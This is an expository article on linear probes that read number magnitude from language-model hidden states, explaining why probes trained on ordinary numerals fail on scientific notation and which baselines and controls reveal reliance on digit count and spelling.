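# Number probes in language models and why they fail on unfamiliar formats

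## How a probe reads a number from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it processes a sentence that contains a number, it computes thousands of internal values. Researchers usually use a probe to test whether the number's size can be recovered from these values. A probe is a small model, in most cases linear, trained to predict a property of the text from the internal values. The researcher runs the unchanged language model on texts with known numbers, records the internal values, fits the probe on most of the records and checks its predictions on the rest.

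Number probes often score close to perfect in this check, but the same probes can do badly when the numbers are written differently, for instance as 5.8 × 10^2 where the training data had 580. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that probes trained on either of these notations scored much worse on the other. A numeral is the written form of a number, so 580 and 5.8 × 10^2 are two numerals for the same number, in different notations. The notation and the wording around the numeral together make up the format.

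### Tokens and hidden states

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ in how they cut numbers, and *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) surveys the main methods. GPT-3 used a general compression method that gives frequent strings their own token, so 710 may have one while 711 does not. Llama 2 and Mistral cut every number into single digits. GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and cuts longer numbers into groups of three from the left. More recent models still differ. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the Qwen models among those that use single digits, and the newer Llama and open GPT models among those that use groups of up to three.

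The documentation of PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* gives the splitting rule for Llama 3. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying that rule by hand to the two numerals, leaving out spaces.

| Numeral | Single-digit tokenizer (Llama 2, Mistral) | Three-digit tokenizer (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | `5` `8` `0` | `580` |
| 5.8 × 10^2 | `5` `.` `8` `×` `1` `0` `^` `2` | `5` `.` `8` `×` `10` `^` `2` |

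The ordinary numeral ends in a digit or a group of digits. The scientific one ends in its exponent.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral-7B. Each layer updates every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Mistral-7B. Layers also move information between tokens through attention, which adds to one token's vector a weighted mixture of information from others. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

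That restriction largely determines where to put a number probe. At the `5` of 580, Llama 2's input so far is the same as it would be for 5, 58 or 5.8. A hidden state can depend on the whole numeral only from its last token onward. There is some evidence that models also gather information at that token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) examined words that span two tokens and found that the second token attends strongly to the first in layers 2 and 3, then largely ignores it, possibly because the model has already combined them. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work that found facts about the Space Needle at the final token of its name.

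Those results concern words and names. For numerals, the closest evidence is in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, where Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025) probed 8-digit numbers one token at a time. In 12345678, a probe could recover 12 at the token `2` and 123 at the token `3`, so the model builds up the value as it reads the digits. Probes could also recover a number at positions well after it, so a number's last token is the earliest sensible place for a probe but not the only one.

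How much of a number's value a probe can get from the last token itself depends on the notation. Llama 3 encodes 580 as a single token, so that token determines the value, and a lookup table could replace the probe. In 5.8 × 10^2, the last token gives only the exponent, and attention has to bring in the 5.8 from several positions earlier.

### The regression

A linear probe predicts a number x from h, the language model's hidden state at the numeral's last token. The probe has a vector w, with one weight for each entry of h, and a constant b. It multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the products, and adds b, so its prediction is w·h + b. Geometrically, w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the prediction depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

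Both Zhu and colleagues and Yuchi and colleagues find w and b by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (log₂ x − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on the squared length of w, and λ sets its strength: 0.1 in Zhu and colleagues, 1 in Yuchi and colleagues. The penalty matters because a probe on Mistral-7B has 4,096 weights and only seven or eight thousand training examples. Without it, the fit could use large weights that cancel each other out to match accidents of the training set. The two values of λ are hard to compare directly, since the force of the penalty depends on the scale of the hidden states and on the number of examples.

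The probe's target is log₂ x, the log-magnitude of the number x, rather than x itself. For 580, the target is 9.18. Zhu and colleagues used numbers from 2 to 10 digits long and chose the log scale for numerical stability over that range. If the target were x, a 1 percent error on five billion would add (50 million)² to the squared error, while reading 50 as 100 would add only 50², so the largest numbers would dominate the fit. On a log scale, errors of the same ratio count equally, and an error by a factor of two is always one unit.

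Using the logarithm as the probe's target also fits how models appear to represent numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the spacing of numbers in hidden states is roughly logarithmic, with large numbers packed more tightly than small ones. The logarithm also makes scientific notation convenient for a linear probe, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. For example, log₂(5.8 × 10^2) = log₂ 5.8 + 2 log₂ 10 ≈ 2.54 + 6.64, so a probe can add a contribution from the exponent to a smaller one from the leading factor. Ordinary digits don't give such a simple sum, because the value of a 5 depends on how many digits follow it.

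### The standard experiment

Later work builds on a study by Zhu and colleagues. They generated 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits. Both numbers in a problem had the same length, and every problem asked for their sum in the same words. They used 80 percent of the problems for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They ran the problems through Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and trained a separate probe at every layer. To read each number in the question, the probe used the model's activations at that number's last digit.

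The correlation between predicted and true log-magnitudes was high at every layer, including the first, and fell slightly in the late ones. R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for, was also high at every layer. But at every layer, fewer than half of the decoded numbers fell within 1 percent of the true value. An earlier version, Zhu, Dai and Sui's *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (2024), tested for exact recovery and found it in fewer than 5 percent of cases. That is a strict test, since recovering a ten-digit number exactly requires an error below one part in a billion.

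The pattern of errors changed with depth. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, predictions for numbers of the same length bunched in flat bands, so the probe was mostly detecting the number of digits. By layer 10 the bands had disappeared and the predictions followed the true values closely. In late layers the predictions became noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number roughly from its length and then refines the estimate.

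They also checked whether the probe was computing something that the model had not. For each problem, they drew a random third number with as many digits as the other two but left it out of the text, then trained probes to predict it. Those probes did consistently worse than the probes for the numbers in the text. A probe that detected only length should have done equally well on all three, so the gap is decent evidence that the hidden states carry more than a digit count, at least in this format.

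It is less certain that the encoding is linear. Zhu and colleagues tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, saw no clear gain over linear ones, and took this as support for a linear or nearly linear encoding. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) got consistently better results with a probe based on sine waves, applied to the vectors that models assign to number tokens before the first layer. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) also recovered numbers digit by digit with circular probes. A successful linear probe shows that one usable direction exists, but the model may also have a richer encoding.

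### Three ways to score a probe

R², squared correlation and median relative error measure different things, and much confusion about failed transfer comes from mixing them up. For example, the numbers 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 have base-2 log-magnitudes of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a hypothetical probe predicts 4.1, 5.9, 8.2 and 9.8.

R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values around their mean:

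R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.10. The mean of the true values is 7, and their squared distances from it add up to 20. So R² is 1 − 0.10/20, or 0.995. A probe that always output 7 would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

Squared correlation measures only how closely the predictions and true values fit a straight line. The calculation uses each prediction's difference from the mean prediction and each true value's difference from the mean true value. The products of the paired differences add up to 19.4, and the squared differences add up to 18.9 for the predictions and 20 for the true values. The squared correlation is therefore 19.4² / (18.9 × 20), or 0.996.

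Median relative error expresses the log₂ errors as a percentage of the original numbers. Yuchi and colleagues define it as 2 to the power of the median absolute error in log₂, minus 1. The absolute errors here are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the median is 0.15 and the median relative error is 2^0.15 − 1, or about 11 percent. The two larger errors occur where the probe decodes 256 as 294 and 1,024 as 891. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, so half the true value and double the true value each count as 100 percent off.

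Three more invented probes show how far the scores can part company.

| Probe | Predictions for 4, 6, 8, 10 | R² | Squared correlation | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 4.1, 5.9, 8.2, 9.8 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 11% |
| Shifted | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 300% |
| Shrunken | 6.25, 6.75, 7.25, 7.75 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 183% |
| One bad miss | 4, 6, 8, 5 | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0% |

The shifted probe makes every number four times too large, and the shrunken probe moves every prediction three quarters of the way towards the mean. Both probes' predictions correlate perfectly with the true values. The last probe gets three numbers exactly right but decodes 1,024 as 32, which greatly lowers R² without changing the median error.

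A single identity connects the first two scores. Let r be the correlation, k the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the true values (both as standard deviations), and d the gap between their means, in standard deviations of the true values. Then

R² = r² − (r − k)² − d²

R² equals the squared correlation minus two penalties, (r − k)² for the wrong scale and d² for the wrong offset, so it can never exceed the squared correlation. The scale penalty is 0.56 for the shrunken probe, and the offset penalty is 0.8 for the shifted one.

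Yuchi and colleagues write that R² equals squared correlation for linear regression. This is true for ordinary least squares on the data used to fit the probe. The best constant b makes the mean prediction equal the mean true value, so d is zero. The best overall scale for w makes k equal to r, since otherwise rescaling the weights would lower the error. Both penalties are then zero. With a ridge penalty, the equality is only approximate on the fitting data, because the penalty pulls predictions towards the mean. On new data, the equality need not hold for either method. If a probe keeps a high squared correlation on a new format but its R² falls sharply, its direction still tracks magnitude and only its calibration has failed. If both fall sharply, the direction no longer tracks magnitude.

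R² also depends on the range of the test numbers. For numbers spread evenly over lengths from 2 to 10 digits, as in Zhu and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the base-2 log-magnitude is about 8.6. An R² of 0.99 then still allows a root-mean-square error of 0.86, or a factor of 1.8, so a probe with a nearly perfect score may get only the order of magnitude right.

The regression puts weight on any feature of the hidden state that correlates with log₂ x in the training examples. That feature may be a general code for size, the number of digits, or the token after the `^`. Held-out examples in the same format have the same correlations, so a probe can score well on the usual test by relying on any of them. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the model represents magnitude or whether magnitude can only be worked out from this format.

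## Swapping probes between ordinary and scientific notation

Language models often answer wrongly when asked whether 5.7 × 10^2 or 580 is larger. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on such questions to find out whether the hidden states still contain both sizes. They posted the study in February 2026 and presented it in March at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. They trained most of their probes on both notations at once. As a side check, they also swapped a probe from one notation to the other, which they report in a footnote for only one model, Mistral-7B.

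### The number pairs

The experiment used 11,200 pairs of whole numbers, 1,400 for each length from 2 to 9 digits. In each pair, the researchers picked one number at random and rewrote it in scientific notation, so 570 and 580 might become 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. They put every pair into the question "Which is larger, a or b?" and used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing. Each pair has one number in each notation, so the training set contains 8,000 numbers in ordinary notation and 8,000 in scientific notation.

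The researchers fitted a separate ridge probe for every layer and used the validation pairs to decide which layer to use.

Yuchi and colleagues call the ordinary numerals in the swap "decimals", but they are integers such as 580, so the swap scores cover only integers. They also built a second dataset by adding up to four random decimal digits to each number before converting one of the pair, which gives questions such as 570.23 against 8.716 × 10^2. They treat the two datasets as interchangeable for their own experiments, but the two may not be interchangeable for a swapped probe. In 570.23, the last token is a digit after the point, and the total number of digits no longer determines the number's size.

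The numbers also cover a narrow range of exponents. They are integers of 2 to 9 digits, so their exponents in scientific notation run from 1 to 8. Negative exponents never occur, although writers often use scientific notation for very small quantities.

### The scores and what they mean in factors

The probe trained on both notations was almost perfect, and the swapped probes were far worse. The last column below converts each R² into a root-mean-square error, given as the factor by which the decoded number misses the true one.

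| Training numerals | Test numerals | R² | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both notations | Both notations | above 0.998 | below a factor of 1.3 |
| Ordinary | Scientific | 0.56 | at least a factor of about 34 |
| Scientific | Ordinary | 0.34 | at least a factor of about 75 |

Converting R² to an error factor requires the variance of log₂ x in the test numbers, which can be calculated from the test design if the values are uniform within each digit length. Differences between the eight equally common lengths contribute 57.93 and the spread within each length adds 0.72, for a total of about 58.7. An R² of 0.56 leaves 44 percent of that variance, or 25.8, as mean squared error. The square root is 5.08, which corresponds to an error factor of 2^5.08, or about 34. For an R² of 0.34, the same steps give a root-mean-square error of 6.22 and a factor of about 75.

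A probe that is off by a factor of 34 would decode 580 as about 17 or 20,000. One that is off by a factor of 75 would decode it as about 8 or 43,500. These errors are large, but a probe that ignored its input and always gave the mean log-magnitude would do worse. It would decode every number as about 150,000, with a root-mean-square error of a factor of about 200. Some information about size therefore survives the swap in both directions.

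The drop is too large to be sampling noise, which is roughly 0.02 for scores of this size with 1,600 test numerals. A few very large errors could still account for much of the drop. The median relative error would show whether they do, but Yuchi and colleagues don't report it for the swapped probes. For their probes trained on both notations, it was about 2.3 percent.

### Why a probe trained on one notation is underdetermined

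Yuchi and colleagues describe the single-notation probes as underdetermined. The term makes sense loosely, because many different directions fit the training numerals almost equally well and the data give little reason to prefer one of them. The probes don't meet the strict algebraic definition, in which a problem has fewer equations than unknowns and so many solutions fit equally well. A probe on Mistral-7B has 8,000 training numerals for 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the constant), and ridge regression always has exactly one solution anyway.

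A hypothetical two-entry hidden state shows how this can make a swapped probe inaccurate. Suppose the first entry equals a number's log-magnitude in both notations, while the second equals it for ordinary numerals but is constant for scientific ones. On ordinary numerals, a probe makes the same predictions whether it uses the first entry, the second, or any weighted average of the two. The ridge penalty favours an equal split, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. On scientific numerals, only the first entry varies with magnitude, so the predictions have half the spread they should and R² is at most 0.75.

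The result is worse if the format-specific entry is larger. If the second entry is twice the log-magnitude on ordinary numerals, the exact fit with the smallest norm has weights of 0.2 and 0.4, so four fifths of each prediction comes from the entry that works only in ordinary notation. On scientific numerals, R² can't exceed 0.36. Ridge regression gives more weight to features with larger values in the hidden state, whether or not they generalise.

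In this example, the swapped probe fails even though the model has a perfect shared code for magnitude. Adding scientific numerals to the training data would fix the probe, because only the first entry fits both notations. This could explain the score above 0.998, although a probe trained on both notations can also succeed without a shared direction.

### Offset, scale or direction

The swapped probes' low R² could come from a wrong offset, a wrong scale or a direction that correlates only weakly with magnitude. The identity that links R² to squared correlation shows how large each error would have to be to produce the two scores on its own.

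| Sole cause of the low score | R² of 0.56 | R² of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong offset | every number off by the same factor of 34 | every number off by the same factor of 75 |
| Wrong scale | predictions have 34% of the true spread | predictions have 19% of the true spread |
| Wrong direction | correlation of 0.75 | correlation of 0.58 |

In the first two rows, fitting a new offset and scale on a few examples in the new notation could repair the probe, but this would not work in the third row. Yuchi and colleagues report neither the slope nor the offset of the swapped predictions, so their scores don't distinguish between these cases or mixtures of them.

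They treat R² and squared correlation as equal, so it is also unclear which formula produced 0.56 and 0.34. Other fields have the same problem. *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models*, a study of how to score predictions of traits from genes, lists squared correlation as one of the three most common definitions of R² on test data.

*Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* points out that correlation compares the true values with a line refitted to the new data. Squared correlation is therefore the R² a probe would get if someone first corrected its offset and scale using the test answers. Even a probe whose predictions run in reverse can get a perfect score. The documentation of *r2_score*, scikit-learn's function for computing R², gives an example with true values of 1, 2 and 3 and predictions of 3, 2 and 1. The function returns −3, while the squared correlation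 is 1.

If 0.56 and 0.34 are squared correlations, the third row of the table applies, meaning that the direction no longer fully tracks magnitude. Any errors of offset or scale would add to the probe's error, so the true R² would be lower than the reported figure, which is why the factors of 34 and 75 are minimums. If the scores instead come from the ordinary formula for R², the direction could still track magnitude perfectly. Zhu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their own experiments by reporting the correlation and an "out-of-sample R²" separately.

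### The choice of layer

The two swaps may also have used different layers of the model. In Yuchi and colleagues' experiments, the best probes for scientific notation were near the last layers. Probes for ordinary integers tend to peak earlier, and Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy of such probes declined in late layers. If each probe was tested at its own best layer, the 0.56 and the 0.34 come from different sets of hidden states, and it would be wrong to conclude that ordinary notation gives the more general probe. The lower score could instead result from how late layers process ordinary numerals.

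Validating probes in a single notation is also a poor way to find a layer where they transfer well. Zhu and colleagues got a high R² at every layer, so tiny differences in fit may decide which layer is chosen, even though the layers could differ a great deal in how well their probes transfer. A probe from a middle layer might fit its own notation almost as well as the best probe and do much better on the other notation. To find out, researchers would have to score the swapped probes at every layer, in both directions. Comparing the two directions at the same layer would also rule out depth as an explanation for the gap between 0.56 and 0.34.

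### The pairing of the numbers

The design of the pairs is another complication. Yuchi and colleagues generated them by digit length, and their examples suggest that both numbers in a pair have the same length, as 570 and 580 do. If so, the model has already read a number of the same order of magnitude when it reaches the second numeral. Zhu and colleagues could recover a number's value at positions well after it, so a probe at the second numeral may partly be detecting the first number's value.

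Traces of the first numeral in a pair could distort the swap in either direction. The two numerals are always in different notations, so a probe trained on ordinary numerals in second place might learn to use traces of the preceding exponent. Those traces would be missing from its test data, which would lower its score. Traces that look alike in both notations would raise it. Scoring only the numerals in first place would settle the question, since a token's representation can't depend on later tokens.

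### One model and one prompt

Yuchi and colleagues trained their mixed-notation probes on several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but they give swapped scores only for Mistral-7B. These scores probably differ between models, if only because some tokenizers split 580 into digits and others keep it as a single token. Producing the missing scores would take little compute. The researchers report that extracting the hidden states for the full dataset takes a few hours on one A100 GPU, and that training and testing the probes takes about 40 minutes per model.

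The fixed question is a more serious limit on what the near-perfect scores mean. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3 percent error to overfitting to very specific prompt formats. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned quirks of its training examples and does badly on new examples from the same source. These probes did very well on new numbers in the same question, so any overfitting is to the format.

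The swap supports this explanation only indirectly. It changes the notation but not the question, so it shows that a probe can depend on how a number is written. An experiment would have to keep 580 as 580 and change the text around it to show that a probe depends on the wording. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It found that probes trained on natural text worked much better on arithmetic templates than probes trained on the templates worked on natural text.

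Yuchi and colleagues used one prompt throughout, and write that in hindsight they should have randomly varied its format and worked examples within the test set. They had reason to suspect that the prompt mattered, because reversing the two numbers in the worked example reversed which position Llama-2 always chose in its answers. Varying the prompt in the test set would show how much the probes depend on it. Reducing that dependence would require varying the prompt in the training set too, so that features tied to one wording no longer reliably predict magnitude.

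## How much of a high score the spelling of a numeral can explain

A positive whole number with more digits is always larger than one with fewer, so a probe could score well by detecting only the number of digits. Digit count is a surface feature, meaning a property of a numeral's spelling that correlates with magnitude. A short calculation gives the score a probe would get from digit count alone.

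### Counting digits

The calculation uses numbers of 2 to 9 digits, with all eight lengths equally common, as in the data of Yuchi and colleagues. It assumes that values are uniformly distributed within each length. The calculation is simplest in log₁₀ units, where one unit is a factor of ten, and R² is the same in any base.

A number with L digits is 10^(L−1) times a leading factor between 1 and 10. Its logarithm is therefore L − 1 plus the logarithm of the leading factor. These two parts vary independently, so their variances add up. Eight equally common lengths have a variance of (8² − 1)/12, or 5.25. The logarithm of the leading factor has a variance of about 0.065. A predictor that knows only the length gets the first part right and misses the second, so

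R² = 5.25 / (5.25 + 0.065) ≈ 0.988

This predictor decodes every three-digit number as about 475, whether the number is 100, 580 or 999. Its median relative error is about 58 percent. Also giving it the first digit or two makes it far more accurate.

| What the predictor knows | R² | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 0.988 | 58% |
| Number of digits and first digit | 0.9997 | 4.7% |
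| Number of digits and first two digits | above 0.99999 | under 0.5% |

Yuchi and colleagues' mixed-notation probe has a median relative error of 2.3 percent, which is too small for a probe that uses only the number of digits. But this error doesn't rule out a probe that combines the number of digits with the first digit and some information about the second. Yuchi and colleagues report no digit-count baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the probe's R² comes from the number of digits.

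### The exponent token

Scientific notation makes the shortcut even easier. The exponent of a whole number is one less than its number of digits, so it gives the same information as the length. It is also the numeral's last token, and the probe uses the hidden state at that token. Yuchi and colleagues' numbers have only eight different exponents. If each exponent is a single token, a probe with 4,096 weights can almost certainly assign the right value to each of the eight token vectors. It could therefore reach 0.988 using only the token vectors that enter the model's first layer.

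In ordinary notation, a single-digit tokenizer puts the units digit last, and that digit is almost unrelated to the number's size, so information about length has to come from elsewhere in the numeral. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* shows that some of the spelling reaches the last token. Its probes recovered the token just before it from the last token's hidden state with 99 percent accuracy, although accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. In Yuchi and colleagues' experiments, accurate regression became possible only after several layers, which is consistent with the model having to gather the digits first.

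Mistral-7B's scientific-notation probe must have used something besides the identity of the last token to score 0.34 on ordinary numerals. A probe that only looked up the exponent would treat the last digit of an ordinary number as an exponent. It would decode 582 as about 475, but 587 as about 47.5 million. Its predictions would have no correlation with the true values, and its R² would be about −1.

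A probe that works in both ordinary and scientific notation could still be relying on spelling. In Yuchi and colleagues' example, 871.6 becomes 8.716 × 10^2, which keeps every digit. If all their conversions keep every digit, larger whole numbers usually have longer numerals in scientific notation too. A probe that had learned to respond to length could then partly succeed in both notations without any code for magnitude. Testing the probe on numerals whose length and value vary independently would rule this out.

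### Why R² flatters a probe on a wide range

A wider range of test numbers raises R² even if the errors stay the same. The rows below show how large this effect can be for the digit-counting predictor, whose median relative error is about 58 percent in all of them.

| Lengths in the test set | R² from counting digits |
|---|---|
| 3 digits only | 0 |
| 2 to 3 digits | 0.79 |
| 2 to 4 digits | 0.91 |
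| 2 to 9 digits | 0.988 |
| 1 to 20 digits | 0.998 |

The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* makes the same point about regression in general and recommends measuring prediction error with mean squared error.

Another remedy is to measure R² within each digit length, where a probe that only counts digits scores 0. For lengths of 2 to 9 digits, the total variance is about 82 times the variance within a length, so the pooled within-length R² is about 1 − 82 × (1 − R²), where R² is the overall score. An overall R² of 0.988 corresponds to a within-length R² of roughly 0, and 0.998 corresponds to about 0.84. A probe with an overall R² of 0.95 does much worse than one that only counts digits.

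*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) similarly separates order of magnitude from finer precision when testing probes that predict the number a model is about to write. It tests order of magnitude first, then tests finer precision on data limited to values between −1 and 1.

A low R² can be misleading too. On numbers in scientific papers, Yuchi and colleagues' probe had an R² of only 0.51, but its median relative error was about 19 percent. That is a third of the digit counter's error, although the digit counter had a far higher R².

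### More dimensions than examples

Apart from spelling, a probe's size can also inflate its score. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any targets exactly, even random ones. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Jon-Paul Cacioli trained probes on 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, using hidden states with 4,096 dimensions. The probes reached an R² of 1.0 at every layer. Cacioli attributes the perfect scores to the number of dimensions and calls choosing a layer by such scores degenerate.

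Cacioli therefore checked the probe's direction with principal component analysis, which finds the axis of greatest variation in the hidden states without using the target values. To pass the check, this axis had to have a correlation above 0.8 with log-magnitude, and it did. This supports the probe's general direction, but with only 26 numbers, many other directions would fit them equally well.

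A held-out test reveals when a probe has merely fitted its training examples exactly, but only if the test numbers did not appear in training. A probe fitted to the vector for 300 in one sentence may also give the right value for 300 in another. Yuchi and colleagues had far more examples than Cacioli, but short numbers must still repeat in their data. If they drew numbers independently, their training set had about 2,000 examples with two-digit numbers, but there are only 90 different two-digit numbers. Almost every two-digit test number would then have appeared in training, as would about nine in ten three-digit ones. Repeats would be rare among numbers of five or more digits.

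A probe can also score poorly on held-out data because it had too few training examples, even if the hidden states contain the information. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which describes probes on activations with 5,376 dimensions, one score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852.

Even with a large training set, a high probe score doesn't show what the model has learned. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites a classic result that a linear model can recover very complicated targets from enough random features, which are fixed nonlinear functions with randomly chosen weights. A probe might therefore recover a number's size from a network with thousands of random features of the numeral's spelling, even if training had never taught the network anything about size.

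### Baselines that see only the spelling

The most direct way to check how much surface features explain is to fit a second regression using only those features. For numbers, the inputs could be the digit count, the exponent, the first digit and the identity of the last token. If the probe clearly beats this baseline on the same test numbers, those features can't account for its whole score.

Researchers already use such baselines for other properties. *How Much is Left?* (2026) examines probes that predict how many tokens a model's answer will contain. In one setting, a regression on the prompt's length and weighted word counts achieved about half of the probe's improvement over always guessing the median. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares probes for word categories with a baseline that uses only simple facts about each token, such as its length in characters, its frequency and whether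 it consists of digits.

A baseline can rule out only the features it contains as explanations for a probe's score. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader baseline, made of all strings of three to five characters in the text. For numbers, though, a sufficiently rich baseline would always score at least as high as the probe, because the full spelling determines the value exactly.

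Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove a general version of this point. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain more information about a property than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues instead measure the gain, the extra information in the hidden states compared with a version from which some information has been deliberately removed. If that version keeps only the digit count, the gain is the information the hidden states contain about the leading factor. R² within digit lengths is a rough linear measure of this gain.

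### Shuffled labels

In a shuffled-label control, researchers randomly reassign the target values among the training examples and retrain the probe. The retrained probe should score about 0 or lower on new numbers. If it scores well, something is wrong with the test, such as a leak between training and test data.

Shuffling the target values is a good check against exact fits to random targets, but a probe that only counts digits passes it easily. Shuffling breaks every link between numerals and their values, including the link between digit count and size, so the digit counter's score falls from 0.988 to about 0, as a better probe's would.

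*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the method to regression. It repeats the shuffling ten times and reports the proportion by which the real probe's error is lower than the shuffled probe's average error. This measure can make a probe look as good as R² does, because the two are nearly identical when the error is squared error and the shuffled probe does no better than guessing the mean.

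Shuffling labels only among numbers of the same length is a much better control for number probes. It preserves the link between length and size but removes any finer link between a number and its label. The shuffled probe could then still score close to 0.988, and only the real probe's advantage over it would be evidence that the probe reads more than length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it.

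### Random vectors and untrained networks

A probe may also score well because of assumptions built into its formula. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* uses a probe based on sine waves, which might impose a pattern that the model lacks. To check this, Kadlčík and colleagues replaced the vectors for number tokens with random ones, and separately shuffled the real vectors among the numbers. They required the probe's accuracy to fall to zero in both cases. They also tested each probe on number tokens left out of its training data.

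These checks show that the answers depend on the model's vectors, but not which property of a number the vectors encode, because random vectors contain no information about either the number's spelling or its size.

An untrained network is a more demanding comparison, because its hidden states still depend on the spelling. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The probes were 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo and 96.3 percent accurate on an untrained network that processed the same initial word vectors. If a number probe did equally well on trained and untrained networks, its score would be no evidence that training had produced a code for magnitude.

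### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's main proposal was the control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

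A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was much better at memorising. Accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but selectivity was higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the word itself.

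The method doesn't transfer directly to numbers. Assigning a random target to each number would test memorisation only for numbers that occur in both the training and test data, which excludes most long ones. Assigning a random target to each digit length would be more useful, because it would measure how easily the probe can look up an answer from the length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses an equivalent control, with one random label for each position.

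Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe, since it gives the best estimate of the information in the hidden states. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the comparison with a control task has its own error, which is small only if the probe fits both tasks about equally well.

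The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had assumed that a high control score reflects the probe, but the 2022 paper questions this because the representation may itself make words easy to identify. Selectivity is still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property.

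### Why these controls miss dependence on format

All of these controls train and test the probe in the same format, so a direction that tracks magnitude only in that format can pass every one of them. For example, a probe that works only for ordinary numerals can beat a digit-count baseline on them and will fail, as it should, on shuffled labels and random vectors. It will still be useless for numbers in scientific notation, such as 5.8 × 10^2.

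*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) gives a real example from another subject, a probe that detects the nationality of the persona a model adopts when it writes academic text. On held-out texts the probe was 100 percent accurate, compared with 46 percent for a baseline that used only the text. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 50 percent. When the researchers trained the probe on one family of prompts and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 59 to 93 percent. Five of the six combinations were above 84 percent, so the dependence on format was mostly mild, but the controls did not predict the one failure.

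### Evidence for more than spelling

Digit count doesn't explain all that probes recover. Kadlčík and colleagues' probes identified the exact integer between 0 and 999 with near-perfect accuracy in most models. A predictor given only the digit count would be right about once in 900 tries on three-digit numbers. These results would still be possible if the models encoded each digit separately and had no single code for the number's size.

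Cacioli's study is better suited to comparing length with magnitude because it examines how the hidden states are arranged and doesn't depend on a trained probe. Cacioli measured the distance between the hidden states for each of the 325 pairs of the 26 numbers, then tested how well differences in log-magnitude and in digit count each explained these distances. The partial R² was 55 to 63 percent for log-magnitude and 8 to 15 percent for digit count. Each partial R² is the share that one predictor explains of the variance the other leaves unexplained, so the two percentages are shares of different totals.

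This is good evidence that the arrangement reflects more than length, but a change in digit count still had a large effect on distances at most layers. Cacioli also compared the numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings, not their frequencies, so the pattern for numbers is unlikely to come only from small numbers being more common in text.

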